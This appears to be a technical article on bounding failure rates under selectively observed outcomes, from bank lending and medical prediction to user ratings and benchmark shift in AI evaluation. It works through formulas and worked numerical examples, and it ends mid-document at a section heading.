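Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, allow lending decisions to depend on unrecorded information but limit how much this can matter. Among applicants with recorded features x, let r_T(x) be the default rate of those who got a loan, r_U(x) the rate the others would have had, and u(x) the share who got no loan. The analyst chooses a lower limit a(x) and an upper limit b(x) and assumes that

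a(x) ≤ r_U(x) − r_T(x) ≤ b(x)

The default rate among all applicants with those features must then satisfy

r_T(x) + u(x)·a(x) ≤ R(x) ≤ r_T(x) + u(x)·b(x)

Setting both limits to zero gives the missing-at-random estimate, and setting them to −r_T(x) and 1 − r_T(x) gives the no-assumption bounds. The analyst can choose any limits in between. Limits proportional to r_T(x) amount to assuming a multiple for each combination of features. The framework also requires overlap.

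Many older methods assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded information affected the decision. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to assume a limit on the difference in outcomes, because past decisions are hard to reason about. For example, a loan may depend on both the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance, and an analyst may understand the bank's rules but not the applicant's reasons.

### Limits from proxies and from decision-makers

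Analysts can set the limits by judgement or, sometimes, from data on a *proxy*, a related outcome that they observe for everyone. For example, a bank that refused someone a mortgage may still see whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that, among people with the same features, the proxy matches the true outcome as often for rejected applicants as for approved ones.

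Suppose that card and mortgage outcomes match for 90% of approved applicants, and that 6% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card. The assumption implies that the two outcomes would differ for 10% of rejected applicants. The mortgage default rate among rejected applicants would be lowest, at 4%, if that 10% consisted of all the card defaulters, who would have repaid the mortgage, and another 4% who would have defaulted only on the mortgage. It would be highest, at 16%, if all the card defaulters would also have defaulted on the mortgage, along with another 10% who kept up their card payments. If 5% of approved applicants default on their mortgages, the rate for rejected applicants would be between 1 percentage point lower and 11 points higher.

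The bank cannot check whether credit card defaults predict mortgage defaults equally well for approved and refused applicants. People who are refused a loan may rely on their credit cards and default on them for that reason, which would make card defaults a poorer guide to how they would have handled a mortgage.

An *instrument* is something that changes the decision without changing what the outcome would be. Random assignment of applicants to loan officers is an example, if the officers differ in whom they approve. Suppose officer A lends to 80% of her applicants, with 1% of all her applicants getting a loan and defaulting and 79% getting one and repaying. If all her applicants had got loans, between 1% and 21% would have defaulted. Officer B lends to 85% of his applicants, with 12% defaulting and 73% repaying, which gives a range of 12% to 27%. Random assignment gives both officers the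 same mix of applicants, apart from chance, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 12% and 21%. This combined range is 9 points wide, compared with 20 for officer A alone and 15 for officer B alone.

If B had approved everyone A would have approved and some others, A's records would have added nothing, because B's range would have fallen inside A's. Rambachan and colleagues consider such an ordering particularly unlikely among randomly assigned decision-makers. D'Amour describes a similar result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a trial with two lending policies. The tightest bounds use repaid loans and defaults, each taken from whichever policy reveals more of them. An earlier method, called "contraction", compared software only with the most lenient decision-maker. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers applied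 it to bail records and found that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

The instrument is invalid if the bank sends difficult cases to experienced officers, or if an officer affects repayment other than through the approval decision, such as by offering better terms.

### From default rates to the accuracy of a score

The lender also wants to know how accurate its score is, and some measures of accuracy are easier to bound than others. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. For applicants with a score of s and a true default rate of p, it is

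s² + (1 − 2s)·p

The error increases with the default rate p when the score s is below one half and decreases with p when s is above it. The upper bound therefore uses the highest default rate the limits allow for applicants with scores below one half, and the lowest for those with scores above it. The analyst calculates this bound for each kind of applicant and averages the results.

*Calibration* is how closely scores match actual default rates. For example, if scores are well calibrated, about 10% of people with a score near 10% default. The lender knows which applicants have such a score, so only their default rate is uncertain, and averaging the lower and upper limits over these applicants gives the bounds on that rate.

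The *true positive rate* is the share of defaulters whom the score flags as risky, and the *false positive rate* is the share of repayers whom it flags. Both are harder to bound because nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have defaulted, which makes the denominator uncertain as well as the numerator. Suppose a bank has 20 known defaulters, of whom its score flagged 12. The bank's limits imply that, among its rejected applicants, between 10 and 30 of the flagged people and between 5 and 15 of the unflagged people would have defaulted. The true positive rate is highest with 30 flagged and 5 unflagged defaulters among the rejected applicants, at 42 out of 55, or 76%. It is lowest with 10 flagged and 15 unflagged, at 22 out of 45, or 49%. An analyst who divided the largest possible number of flagged defaulters, 42, by the smallest possible number of all defaulters, 35, would get 120%,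 because the first count includes 30 flagged defaulters among the rejected applicants and the second includes only 10.

Rambachan and colleagues therefore optimise the whole ratio at once. Standard corrections for estimation error do not apply directly to such ratios, so the team develops a separate estimator and shows that it converges to the true bounds as the amount of data grows.

Scores also need to be compared under the same assumptions about the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, do this when they study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across all possible decision rules. They obtain a single answer only if outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Even without assumptions about how applicants were selected,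 they can sometimes show from the records that an existing yes-or-no rule is inferior. They do so by constructing another rule that is more accurate for both groups being compared and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A lender could then switch to the better rule without knowing how accurate either one is.

### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third were funded, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a risk score on funded applications only. They then assumed that unfunded applicants would default at a rate at least as high as that of funded applicants with the same features, and at most a chosen multiple of it.

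| Measure | Largest multiple | Value at a multiple of 1 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2 | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| AUC | 1.5 | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| AUC, income above median | 1.25 | 0.603 | 0.567 to 0.653 |
| AUC, income below median | 1.25 | 0.616 | 0.581 to 0.654 |

An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks defaulters above repayers no better than guessing. With a multiple of 1.5, the data are consistent with either a weak score or a moderately useful one.

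The squared errors are oddly high. A score that gave every funded applicant a 2% risk would have an error of about 0.02, a seventh of the reported figure. The lower bound could fall below 0.143 only if the score gave some applicants a risk above one half. The figures are more useful for showing how the bounds widen than for judging a realistic credit score.

At a multiple of 1, the score's squared error is 0.169 for applicants with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above it. The score is less accurate for the poorer group at every multiple below 1.69. From 1.69 upwards, the two groups' ranges overlap, and the data no longer establish a difference. Monedo's rejected applicants were roughly twice as likely to go bad as its accepted ones. Recorded features probably explain part of that gap, but it suggests that a multiple of 1.69 is plausible.

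The lower limit is also questionable because it assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones. Some unfunded applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after finding a better one elsewhere, and they may have been safer than those who accepted.

Such assumptions can affect who gets credit. Rambachan and colleagues also built a score that uses the upper bound on each applicant's risk, with the largest multiple set to 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to that score would change the decision on 10.1% of them.

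### A bound for medical prediction models

Hospitals record outcomes only for the patients who come to them. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives an upper bound on the *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions, that a model trained on such a sample could have in a wider target population.

Developers using the method do not have to choose a limit on the difference, but they must have recorded, within their sample, every variable that affects who enters it. For the target population, they need individual data on at least one of these variables, such as income, and the means and variances of the rest. They do not need outcomes for that population. The method assumes that people who match on all the selection variables have the same mix of features and outcomes inside and outside the sample, and that the sample contains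 every kind of person found in the target population.

The bound is the sample's average loss after multiplying each patient's loss by two weights.

1. The first weight makes the sample match the target population on the variables with individual data. If people on low incomes are half as common in the sample as in the target population, each of them counts double.
2. The second weight covers the remaining selection variables, such as disability. For each combination of features and outcome, it finds the disability group in which that combination is most common, among people with the same income, and uses that group's frequency in place of the average.

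Suppose that, within one income group, the model is wrong for 5% of patients without a disability and 15% of patients with one. The developers do not know what share of that income group in the target population has a disability, so the bound on the error rate is at least 15%. It can be higher because the method picks the worst disability group separately for each combination of features and outcome.

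Developers may not know which variables affect selection. To search for them, Liu and colleagues weight the sample so that its averages match the target population's, and keep the variables that the weights depend on.

They first tested the bound on synthetic data, where it was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 90% of tasks. They then simulated drawing a biased sample from a target population of 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme. The bound held in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the best of the main alternatives. It was also tight enough to be useful. In 95% of cases it exceeded the true loss by no more than 0.17 on the log-loss scale, which penalises confident wrong predictions most.

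The comparison somewhat favors the bound, because the alternatives estimate the loss and are not designed to stay above it. An accurate estimate would fall below the true loss about half the time, and three of the four alternatives did so on the synthetic data. Liu and colleagues also chose tasks on which the model performed noticeably worse in the target population, so the success rates may not apply to other tasks.

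The last test used a real difference between populations. The sample was MIMIC-IV, a set of emergency patients' records from one US hospital, and the target population was All of Us. The bound came close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The result for predicting death in hospital could not be checked because the true loss was unknown.

Small samples and strong selection can make the calculated bound lower than the true loss. Liu and colleagues offer diagnostics for these problems, but the diagnostics could miss a reason for selection that nobody recorded. Users of their method don't have to judge how different the missing people are, but they do have to judge that the records contain every reason those people are missing.

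### Blocked and unreviewed AI requests as an analogy

None of these studies examined requests to an AI assistant, but a request that a filter blocks before the model answers resembles a rejected loan application, because nobody learns whether the model would have failed. This matters when the company considers loosening the filter. Blocked requests cause no failures if the filter stays as it is. An answer that no reviewer reads differs slightly, because a failure may already have happened without anyone recording it.

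The company could look for the same sources of limits. An automated classifier that scores every answer could be a proxy, because the company can measure how often it agrees with human reviewers on the answers they read. Random assignment of users to stricter and looser filter settings could be an instrument. The problem with ratios would also carry over, because the share of harmful answers that a monitor catches has an unknown denominator if nobody reviews the answers it passes.

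The company can often run a blocked request through the model in a closed test environment, which costs far less than it costs a bank to lend to someone likely to default. It may therefore be able to test a random sample of blocked requests and avoid assumptions about them. But a user whose request is blocked may reword it and try again, so a decision about one request can change which others arrive. D'Amour notes that the lending analysis assumes no such interference between cases.

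### The invented company with a limit on the difference

Suppose that the invented company can defend the claim that the failure rate on its untested 30% of traffic is at most 5 percentage points above the tested rate of 2%. The untested rate is then at most 7%, and the overall rate is at most

2% + 0.3·5% = 3.5%

This is below the company's 5% limit. The lower bound is 2% if the company also assumes that untested requests fail at least as often as tested ones, and 1.4% otherwise.

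With the same figures as before, splitting the traffic into English and other languages raises the starting point to 3.1%. The next table applies the same limit on the difference to both language groups.

| Largest difference | Upper bound, one cell | Upper bound, two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 2 points | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 points | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 points | 5.0% | 6.1% |

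The tipping point is 10 points with one cell and about 6.3 points with two.

A limit on the difference between the tested and untested failure rates is easier to defend than a limit on their ratio when the tested rate is close to zero. If the assistant had never failed in the tested group, a limit on the ratio would imply that the untested rate was also zero, however dangerous the untested requests were. A limit of 5 percentage points on the difference would still allow the untested rate to reach 5%.

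The company may also be able to derive such a limit by counting requests in its logs. Suppose 5% of untested requests use a tool that no test includes, and the company is willing to assume that the rest fail as often as tested ones. Even if every request using the tool failed, the failure rate on untested requests would exceed the rate on tested ones by at most 5 percentage points.

A ratio is easier to defend when untested use repeats the same risk more often. If untested conversations have three times as many turns as tested ones, and each turn is equally likely to fail in both, the share of conversations with a failure can be at most three times as high. This bound no longer holds if long conversations make each turn riskier.

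## User ratings that depend on how well the model did

Users decide whether to rate an answer after seeing it, whereas a bank decides whose repayment it will observe before it makes the loan. Someone whose assistant has just deleted a file has a reason to press the thumbs-down button, while someone who got a routine correct answer may not press anything. Ratings are therefore missing not at random, meaning that the chance of getting one depends on the outcome it would record.

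Whether people respond can depend on what they would report, and the pattern varies. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, cite research showing that people with extreme opinions are more likely to review products online, but that the lowest and highest earners are the least likely to report their earnings in surveys. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, expect users of language models to give feedback when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. They say that 0.5% to 5% of interactions in production get any feedback.

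### Correcting for unequal rating rates

Suppose users rate a successful answer with probability a and a failed answer with probability c·a, so c is how many times as often they rate failures. If the true failure rate is r, then N requests produce N·r·c·a ratings of failures and N·(1−r)·a ratings of successes. The share of ratings that are failures is

f = c·r / (c·r + 1 − r)

Both N and a cancel out. Solving for r gives

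r = f / (f + c·(1−f))

Put another way, the odds of failure among the ratings are c times the true odds. The formula assumes that users correctly label the answers they rate. Users need not all behave alike, because c is the average rating rate for failures divided by the average for successes.

The invented company can apply this to the 30% of traffic it has not tested. Suppose users rate 100 of every 1,000 answers in that traffic and mark 20 of those 100 as failures, so f is 20%. The next table shows what these ratings imply for different values of c.

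| Assumed rating ratio (c) | Failures per 1,000 untested requests | Failure rate in untested group | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 111 | 11.1% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 200 | 20% | 7.4% |
| 0.2 | 556 | 56% | 18.1% |

The tipping point is about 1.8. If users rate failures at least that many times as often as successes, the untested group fails at most 12% of the time and the company stays within its 5% limit. Without an assumption about c, the ratings only narrow the untested group's failure rate to between 2% and 92%.

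### Harms that users do not notice or do not want to report

Complaints usually push c above 1, so the system looks worse in the raw ratings than it is. But c is likely to fall below 1 for some safety failures. A user may not notice that a piece of code has a security hole, or that a confident medical answer is wrong. If the assistant reveals another person's data, the person harmed may not be the user who rates the answer. A user who asked for help with a crime and got it has a good reason not to report the answer.

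That last user may even press thumbs-up. The formula cannot correct for this because f must be the share of rated answers that really failed, so an evaluator would first have to check the labels.

A change in c can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose 20% of the ratings for the old version report failures and c is 2, which gives a true failure rate of 11.1%. The new version makes subtler mistakes, so c drops to 0.8, and only 10% of its ratings report failures. Its true failure rate is 12.2%, slightly higher than the old version's, even though the share of ratings that report failures has halved.

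### More ratings of the same kind

Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using the PRISM dataset. In PRISM, 1,500 people scored 68,371 responses from language models for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants saw several responses at a time and chose one. They gave the chosen responses an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1.

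Because PRISM contains a score for every response, the researchers knew the true averages. They drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and then estimated satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. They did this for 63 groups, defined by model and type of conversation, and repeated it 100 times. The bias remained as the samples grew. The 95% intervals should contain the true average 95% of the time, but they contained it much less often.

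A simplified calculation shows why. If participants had chosen exactly half of the responses, the true average would be 67.9. Sampling chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others would give an average of about 63.8, regardless of sample size. A larger sample narrows the interval around 63.8, which makes it less likely to include 67.9.

The selection in this experiment was mild. At the smallest sample size shown, 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's score and whether it was sampled was only about 0.03 in magnitude. Kawano and colleagues report that the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers.

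An automated judge did not solve the problem either. In *prediction-powered inference*, a judge scores every response, and evaluators use a smaller set of human labels to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. If the labels over-represent rejected responses, that estimate is biased too. In PRISM, the judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the participants' scores differed by about 28, so the judge's scores missed most of the difference that drove the selection. The correction works when evaluators label a random sample of responses, or at least know each response's chance of selection and weight for it.

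### A Bayesian correction and what it assumes

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct the ratings using outside knowledge of how people use rating buttons. Their method sorts requests into topics by meaning, estimates the share of good answers in each topic, and averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic. A topic that attracts many complaints therefore gets no more weight than its share of traffic.

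This still leaves the bias within each topic. The operator knows how many requests a topic received, how many got ratings and how many of those ratings were positive. These counts give two equations, one for the number of ratings and one for the share that are positive. The equations have three unknowns: the true share of good answers, the rating rate for good answers and the rating rate for bad ones. As in the company's table, many combinations of these values fit the counts equally well.

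Morandi and Viswanathan narrow the possibilities with *prior distributions*, which describe how plausible different values are before the analyst sees the data. Their prior for the rating rate for good answers is centred on 7%. Their prior for c is centred on 2.5, with about two-thirds of its weight between 1.4 and 4.6. They use no informative prior for the share of good answers.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from language models. They counted answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated bad answers more often than good ones. The ratio between the two rates varied by topic, up to a chosen maximum. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

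| Largest rating ratio in the simulation | Error of the raw average | Error with the priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points over this range, but leaves out the case where users rated good and bad answers equally often, in which the raw average did well. The correction made the estimate worse in that case because the prior encoded a bias that was absent. With a maximum ratio of 10, the method's 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 simulated repetitions, while the interval from a version without the priors never did. The successful intervals were typically about 40 points wide.

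The simulated users behaved in ways that suited the priors. They rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, and the average of 7% is exactly the centre of the prior for that rate. They never rated bad answers less often than good ones. A harm with a c of 0.2 is more than four standard deviations below the centre of the second prior, so the method practically rules out the under-reporting that matters most for safety.

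To set the priors in a new deployment, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest centring c on the number of thumbs-down ratings divided by the number of thumbs-up ratings. For the company's 20 bad and 80 good ratings, this gives 0.25, and the rating formula then returns a failure rate of 50%. Any other counts would also give 50%, because they assume that half of all answers are good. The priors are wide enough for the estimate to move away from 50%, but they pull it back towards that figure. The researchers argue that the assumption does little harm if between 30% and 70% of answers are good. The company's assistant succeeds on 98% of tested requests, so a prior built this way could badly overstate its failures.

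They also say that industry surveys find 1.5 to 6 times as much negative as positive feedback, but they don't name the surveys. Even if c were known to lie in that range, the company's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 5.7%, so it could be below or above the company's limit.

The paper mentions one real deployment, where ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good and the "recovered true quality" was 83%. It cites a 2025 publication that Morandi co-wrote about an earlier version of the method. The word "recovered" suggests that 83% is itself a corrected estimate, so the example is weak evidence of how large the bias was.

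### Shadow variables

Even when a user leaves no rating, the company may have a transcript of the conversation, which might supply a *shadow variable*. This is a measurement that is available for both rated and unrated cases and is related to the outcome, but does not help predict whether someone gave a rating once the true outcome and the recorded features are known. An instrument, by contrast, is related to who gives a rating but not to the outcome.

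An automated classifier that reads every transcript could provide such a measurement. Suppose it flags 15 of the company's 20 rated failures and 8 of its 80 rated successes. It also flags 116 of the 900 unrated answers. If it is a shadow variable, it must flag unrated failures at the same 75% rate and unrated successes at the same 10% rate. Let w_F be the number of unrated failures for every rated failure, and w_S the number of unrated successes for every rated success. Then

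15·w_F + 8·w_S = 116 (flagged)

5·w_F + 72·w_S = 784 (not flagged)

The solution is w_F = 2 and w_S = 10.75. This gives 40 unrated failures, for a total of 60 failures in 1,000 requests, or 6%. The company's overall failure rate is 3.2%, and c is about 3.9. The classifier made many mistakes, but the rated answers showed how often it made each kind.

Rambachan and colleagues used a proxy assumption for loans. Here, that assumption would leave a wide range, from 21 to 253 total failures, because it would specify how often the classifier is wrong but not how many of its mistakes are missed failures.

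Older shadow-variable methods require the measurement to distinguish between all possible outcomes well enough to give a single answer. A yes-or-no judgement generally cannot do this for a five-point rating, because it provides only two equations for five unknowns. Chen and colleagues drop this requirement and call the measurement a *weak shadow variable*. A perfect prediction qualifies, and a language model with a consistent bias can too. Random noise also qualifies, although it is useless.

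When there are too few equations for a single answer, they use *linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the ratios of unrated to rated cases at each rating level. The ratios cannot be negative, and they must reproduce the measurements seen among the unrated cases. The lowest and highest average ratings that satisfy these conditions are sharp bounds under the shadow-variable assumption. If the recorded features divide the cases into groups, the analyst solves the problem in each group and averages the results.

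Sampling error can leave the equations without an exact solution, so Chen and colleagues allow small violations and penalise them. They also find that the ordinary bootstrap, a common way to estimate sampling error by resampling the data, can centre its intervals in the wrong place. In one simulation, the upper and lower confidence limits were each meant to hold 90% of the time, but the upper limit held 82% of the time and the lower one 95%. Drawing much smaller samples without replacement brought both figures close to 90%.

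### When users and the classifier miss the same failures

The data cannot confirm the shadow-variable assumption, and there is a clear reason to doubt it for subtle harms, because a failure that a user overlooks may also be hard for a classifier to spot. Suppose the company's classifier catches 75% of rated failures but only 30% of unrated ones. The same 116 flags would then imply 130 unrated failures instead of 40. The failure rate would be 15% in the untested group and 5.9% overall, which is above the company's limit.

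Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity parameter that limits how much going unrated can depend on whether a case was flagged. Among cases with the same true outcome, the odds of going unrated must stay within a chosen factor of the average odds for that outcome, both for flagged and for unflagged cases. A factor of 1 is the original assumption, and larger factors give wider bounds. For the company, the upper bound on the untested failure rate reaches 12% at a factor of about 1.5. To rely on the estimate of 6%, the company would have to argue that the dependence is weaker than that.

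The language model's instructions also matter. Giving the model information about a user's personality and history may improve its prediction of the rating, but the prediction may also reflect traits that make the user more likely to respond. Chen and colleagues recommend asking the model narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether the system solved the problem, and treating user traits as recorded features instead.

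### Tests on customer-service conversations

To test the method, Chen and colleagues used 3,300 customer-service dialogues from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Independent annotators had rated all of them from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. The researchers asked language models to play people with different personalities and estimate how likely each person was to leave a rating. They used those probabilities to hide some of the ratings.

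Other prompts asked language models to assess the same dialogues from the viewpoint of a particular simulated customer, a typical customer or a service auditor. These assessments correlated only moderately with the true ratings (0.29 to 0.39 on average), but using them narrowed the bounds from an average width of 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the bounds was off by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than the older methods.

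Of the three perspectives, the auditor's gave the narrowest bounds. Yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved did better than five-point scores, with an average width of 0.16. The main results include widths and midpoint errors, but not how often the bounds contained the true average.

The midpoint of the interval can be a poor guide to the worst case. In a separate simulation with ratings from 1 to 6, the bounds ran from 3.893 to 4.132, and the true average was 3.900, near the lower end. A company concerned about safety should look at the unfavourable end of the interval.

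The customer-service experiment also had far more ratings than most deployments. On a five-point scale, the width without a shadow variable is four times the share of missing ratings, so the experiment's width of 2.05 points means about 51% were missing. If only 5% of users gave ratings, that width would be 3.8 points, and any estimate of the classifier's error rates would come from a small and unusual part of the traffic.

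The check of the central assumption is limited as well. Among answers with the same true rating, the probability of responding varied little with the language models' assessments, by less than 4.5 percentage points. But language models had also produced those probabilities, and real customers may decide whether to respond for reasons that a simulated customer would not have. Before relying on the method, a company could have reviewers label a random sample of unrated answers and check whether the classifier's error rates match those for rated answers.

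### Under-reporting in incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar problem, because an incident appears only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using such databases to test its model of how automation turns failures into harm, and lists Manski's bounds among the methods that could help.

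The rating formula does not work here because an incident database contains no successes. With f equal to 100%, it returns a failure rate of 100% for any value of c above zero. An analyst instead needs the total amount of use and the share of incidents that people report. Forty listed incidents from a million uses mean an incident rate of 0.004% if people report every incident and 0.4% if they report one in a hundred. A rise in reports from one year to the next could come from more incidents, more use or greater attention from journalists.

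Srivastava and Sah illustrate their model with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They chose the case partly because its losses and timeline are well documented. Large, sudden losses are hard to hide, so cases like this are more likely to enter a database than a slow leak of personal data.

The model depends on the probability that a failure causes harm. Estimating this probability requires counting the failures that staff caught in time, which outsiders seldom hear about. If a database includes most of the harmful failures but few of the harmless ones, the estimate will be too high, even though the database understates the total number of failures.

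## A language model moved from a known benchmark to altered problems

A company that collects user ratings has at least a few outcomes from the traffic it did not test, but a developer with only benchmark results has none and must estimate the failure rate for users' texts from the benchmark's. Analysts usually adjust the benchmark's rate for the differences they can measure between the two sets of texts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) bounds the error that remains when the two sets also differ in something nobody measured. Its main evaluation example is mathematics, with wrong answers standing in for harmful ones. The tested group is a well-known benchmark, and the untested group is altered versions of its problems. The researchers had the correct answers for both, so they could check the adjusted rate against the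 real one.

### Small edits that change the problem

The MATH benchmark is a public collection of problems from American high-school competitions, and models may have seen its problems and solutions during training. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest MATH problems, and twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each. The simple version changes details such as numbers, but the original method still solves it. The hard version also changes as little text as possible, but it requires a more difficult method because the original no longer works. Both versions have new answers, so a model that repeats the original answer is always wrong.

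In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the solver has to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the wrong attempts, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

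The table converts some of the accuracies from early 2025 into failure rates. The last column divides the failure rate on the hard version by the rate on the original problems. This ratio is the multiple k that an analyst would have needed to assume.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Multiple (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 5.7% | 5.0% | 21.5% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.5% | 9.0% | 21.9% | 2.9 |
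| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 38.0% | 60.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 68.5% | 90.0% | 1.4 |

The models that failed least on the original problems had the largest proportional increases in failure rate, partly because a high starting rate limits how much it can multiply, as in the language tests. Memorisation explains only some of the increase, since the hard altered problems are more difficult than the originals. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors per model and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

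The edits barely change how similar the texts are when measured by software. When the researchers used an altered problem to search the 279 originals with a standard OpenAI text-embedding model, the matching original nearly always came first. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the match always comes first, was 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones.

### Reweighting and the doubly robust estimate

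*Reweighting* counts each tested request more or less heavily so that the tested group resembles the untested one. A request's weight is its kind's share of the untested group divided by that kind's share of the tested group. In the invented company's two-language example, non-English requests make up one seventh of tested requests and two thirds of untested ones, so each tested non-English request gets a weight of about 4.67 and each English one about 0.39. The tested failure rates are 8% for non-English requests and 1% for English ones, which gives a reweighted estimate of 5.7% for the untested group. The resulting overall rate is 3.1%, the same as from adjusting by cells.

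Free text has too many features to be sorted into cells. Instead, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and the analyst estimates the weights from those numbers. The analyst can also train a second model on the same numbers to predict how likely each request is to end in failure.

The *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights and the predictions. It starts with the average predicted failure rate for the untested requests, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the tested ones. Suppose the company's predictor correctly gives 1% for English but wrongly gives 6% for other languages. Its average prediction for the untested group is 4.3%. On tested non-English requests, its prediction is 2 points too low. After weighting, this error adds 1.3 points and brings the estimate back to 5.7%. The method is called doubly robust because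 the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

This protection covers mistakes in using the recorded information, but it doesn't help when both models lack the relevant information. Lin and colleagues distinguish differences that lie outside the text, such as who wrote it and why, from differences that are in the text but missing from the representation. For example, a human reader can see that a hard problem needs a new method, but if the representation places it close to the original, the weights and the predictions will both treat the two as nearly the same.

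### A bound on the error from omitted variables

Lin and colleagues take their bound from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who worked out the error that *omitted variables*, meaning relevant features missing from the analysis, cause in a wide class of estimates. Let y be 1 if a tested request ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Let g be its predicted failure rate and w its weight, both based on the representation, and let g* and w* be the values an analyst would use if nothing were missing. The error of the adjusted estimate is then the average, over tested requests, of

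(g* − g)·(w* − w)

An omitted variable therefore does harm only if it helps predict failure and is also more or less common in the untested group. Splitting this average into parts gives the bound:

error² ≤ ρ²·C_Y²·C_D²·σ²·ν²

| Term | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Average of (y − g)², the squared prediction error | Data |
| ν² | Average of w², which is 1 if all weights are equal and larger if they are not | Data |
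| C_Y² | Average of (g* − g)² divided by σ², the share of the prediction error that omitted variables would explain | Judgement |
| C_D² | Proportional increase in the average squared weight if nothing were omitted | Judgement |
| ρ | Correlation between g* − g and w* − w | Judgement |

C_Y lies between 0 and 1 and ρ between −1 and 1, but C_D has no upper limit. The analyst sets the largest plausible value of each, and these values affect the result only through their product.

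The definition of ρ in the 2026 paper needs correcting before anyone uses the bound. Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation and then square it again in the formula, but in the theorem and proof by Chernozhukov and colleagues, ρ is the plain correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, the squared version uses 0.25 instead and halves the bound, so the real error could exceed it.

The other correction concerns the starting point. The 2026 paper adds the permitted error to the estimate that uses all the omitted variables. Nobody can compute that estimate, which would already be the right answer. Chernozhukov and colleagues add the permitted error to, and subtract it from, the estimate the analyst has.

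Suppose the company's representation shows some difference between tested and untested requests, with ν² = 1.2, but nothing in it predicts failure. The adjusted estimate for the untested group stays at 2%, and σ is √(0.02·0.98) = 0.14. With a parameter product of 0.1, the permitted error is

0.1·0.14·√1.2 = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The untested failure rate could then be as high as 3.5%, and the overall rate 2.5%.

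| Product ρ·C_Y·C_D | Permitted error | Highest untested rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 points | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.6 points | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.65 | 10.0 points | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 15.3 points | 17.3% | 6.6% |

The tipping point is reached when the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D is about 0.65. An analyst who does not want to judge ρ and C_Y can set both to 1, as Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest, which leaves only C_D. The company would then stay within its limit as long as including the omitted variables would raise the average squared weight from 1.2 to no more than about 1.7.

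### The experiment with GPT-4.1

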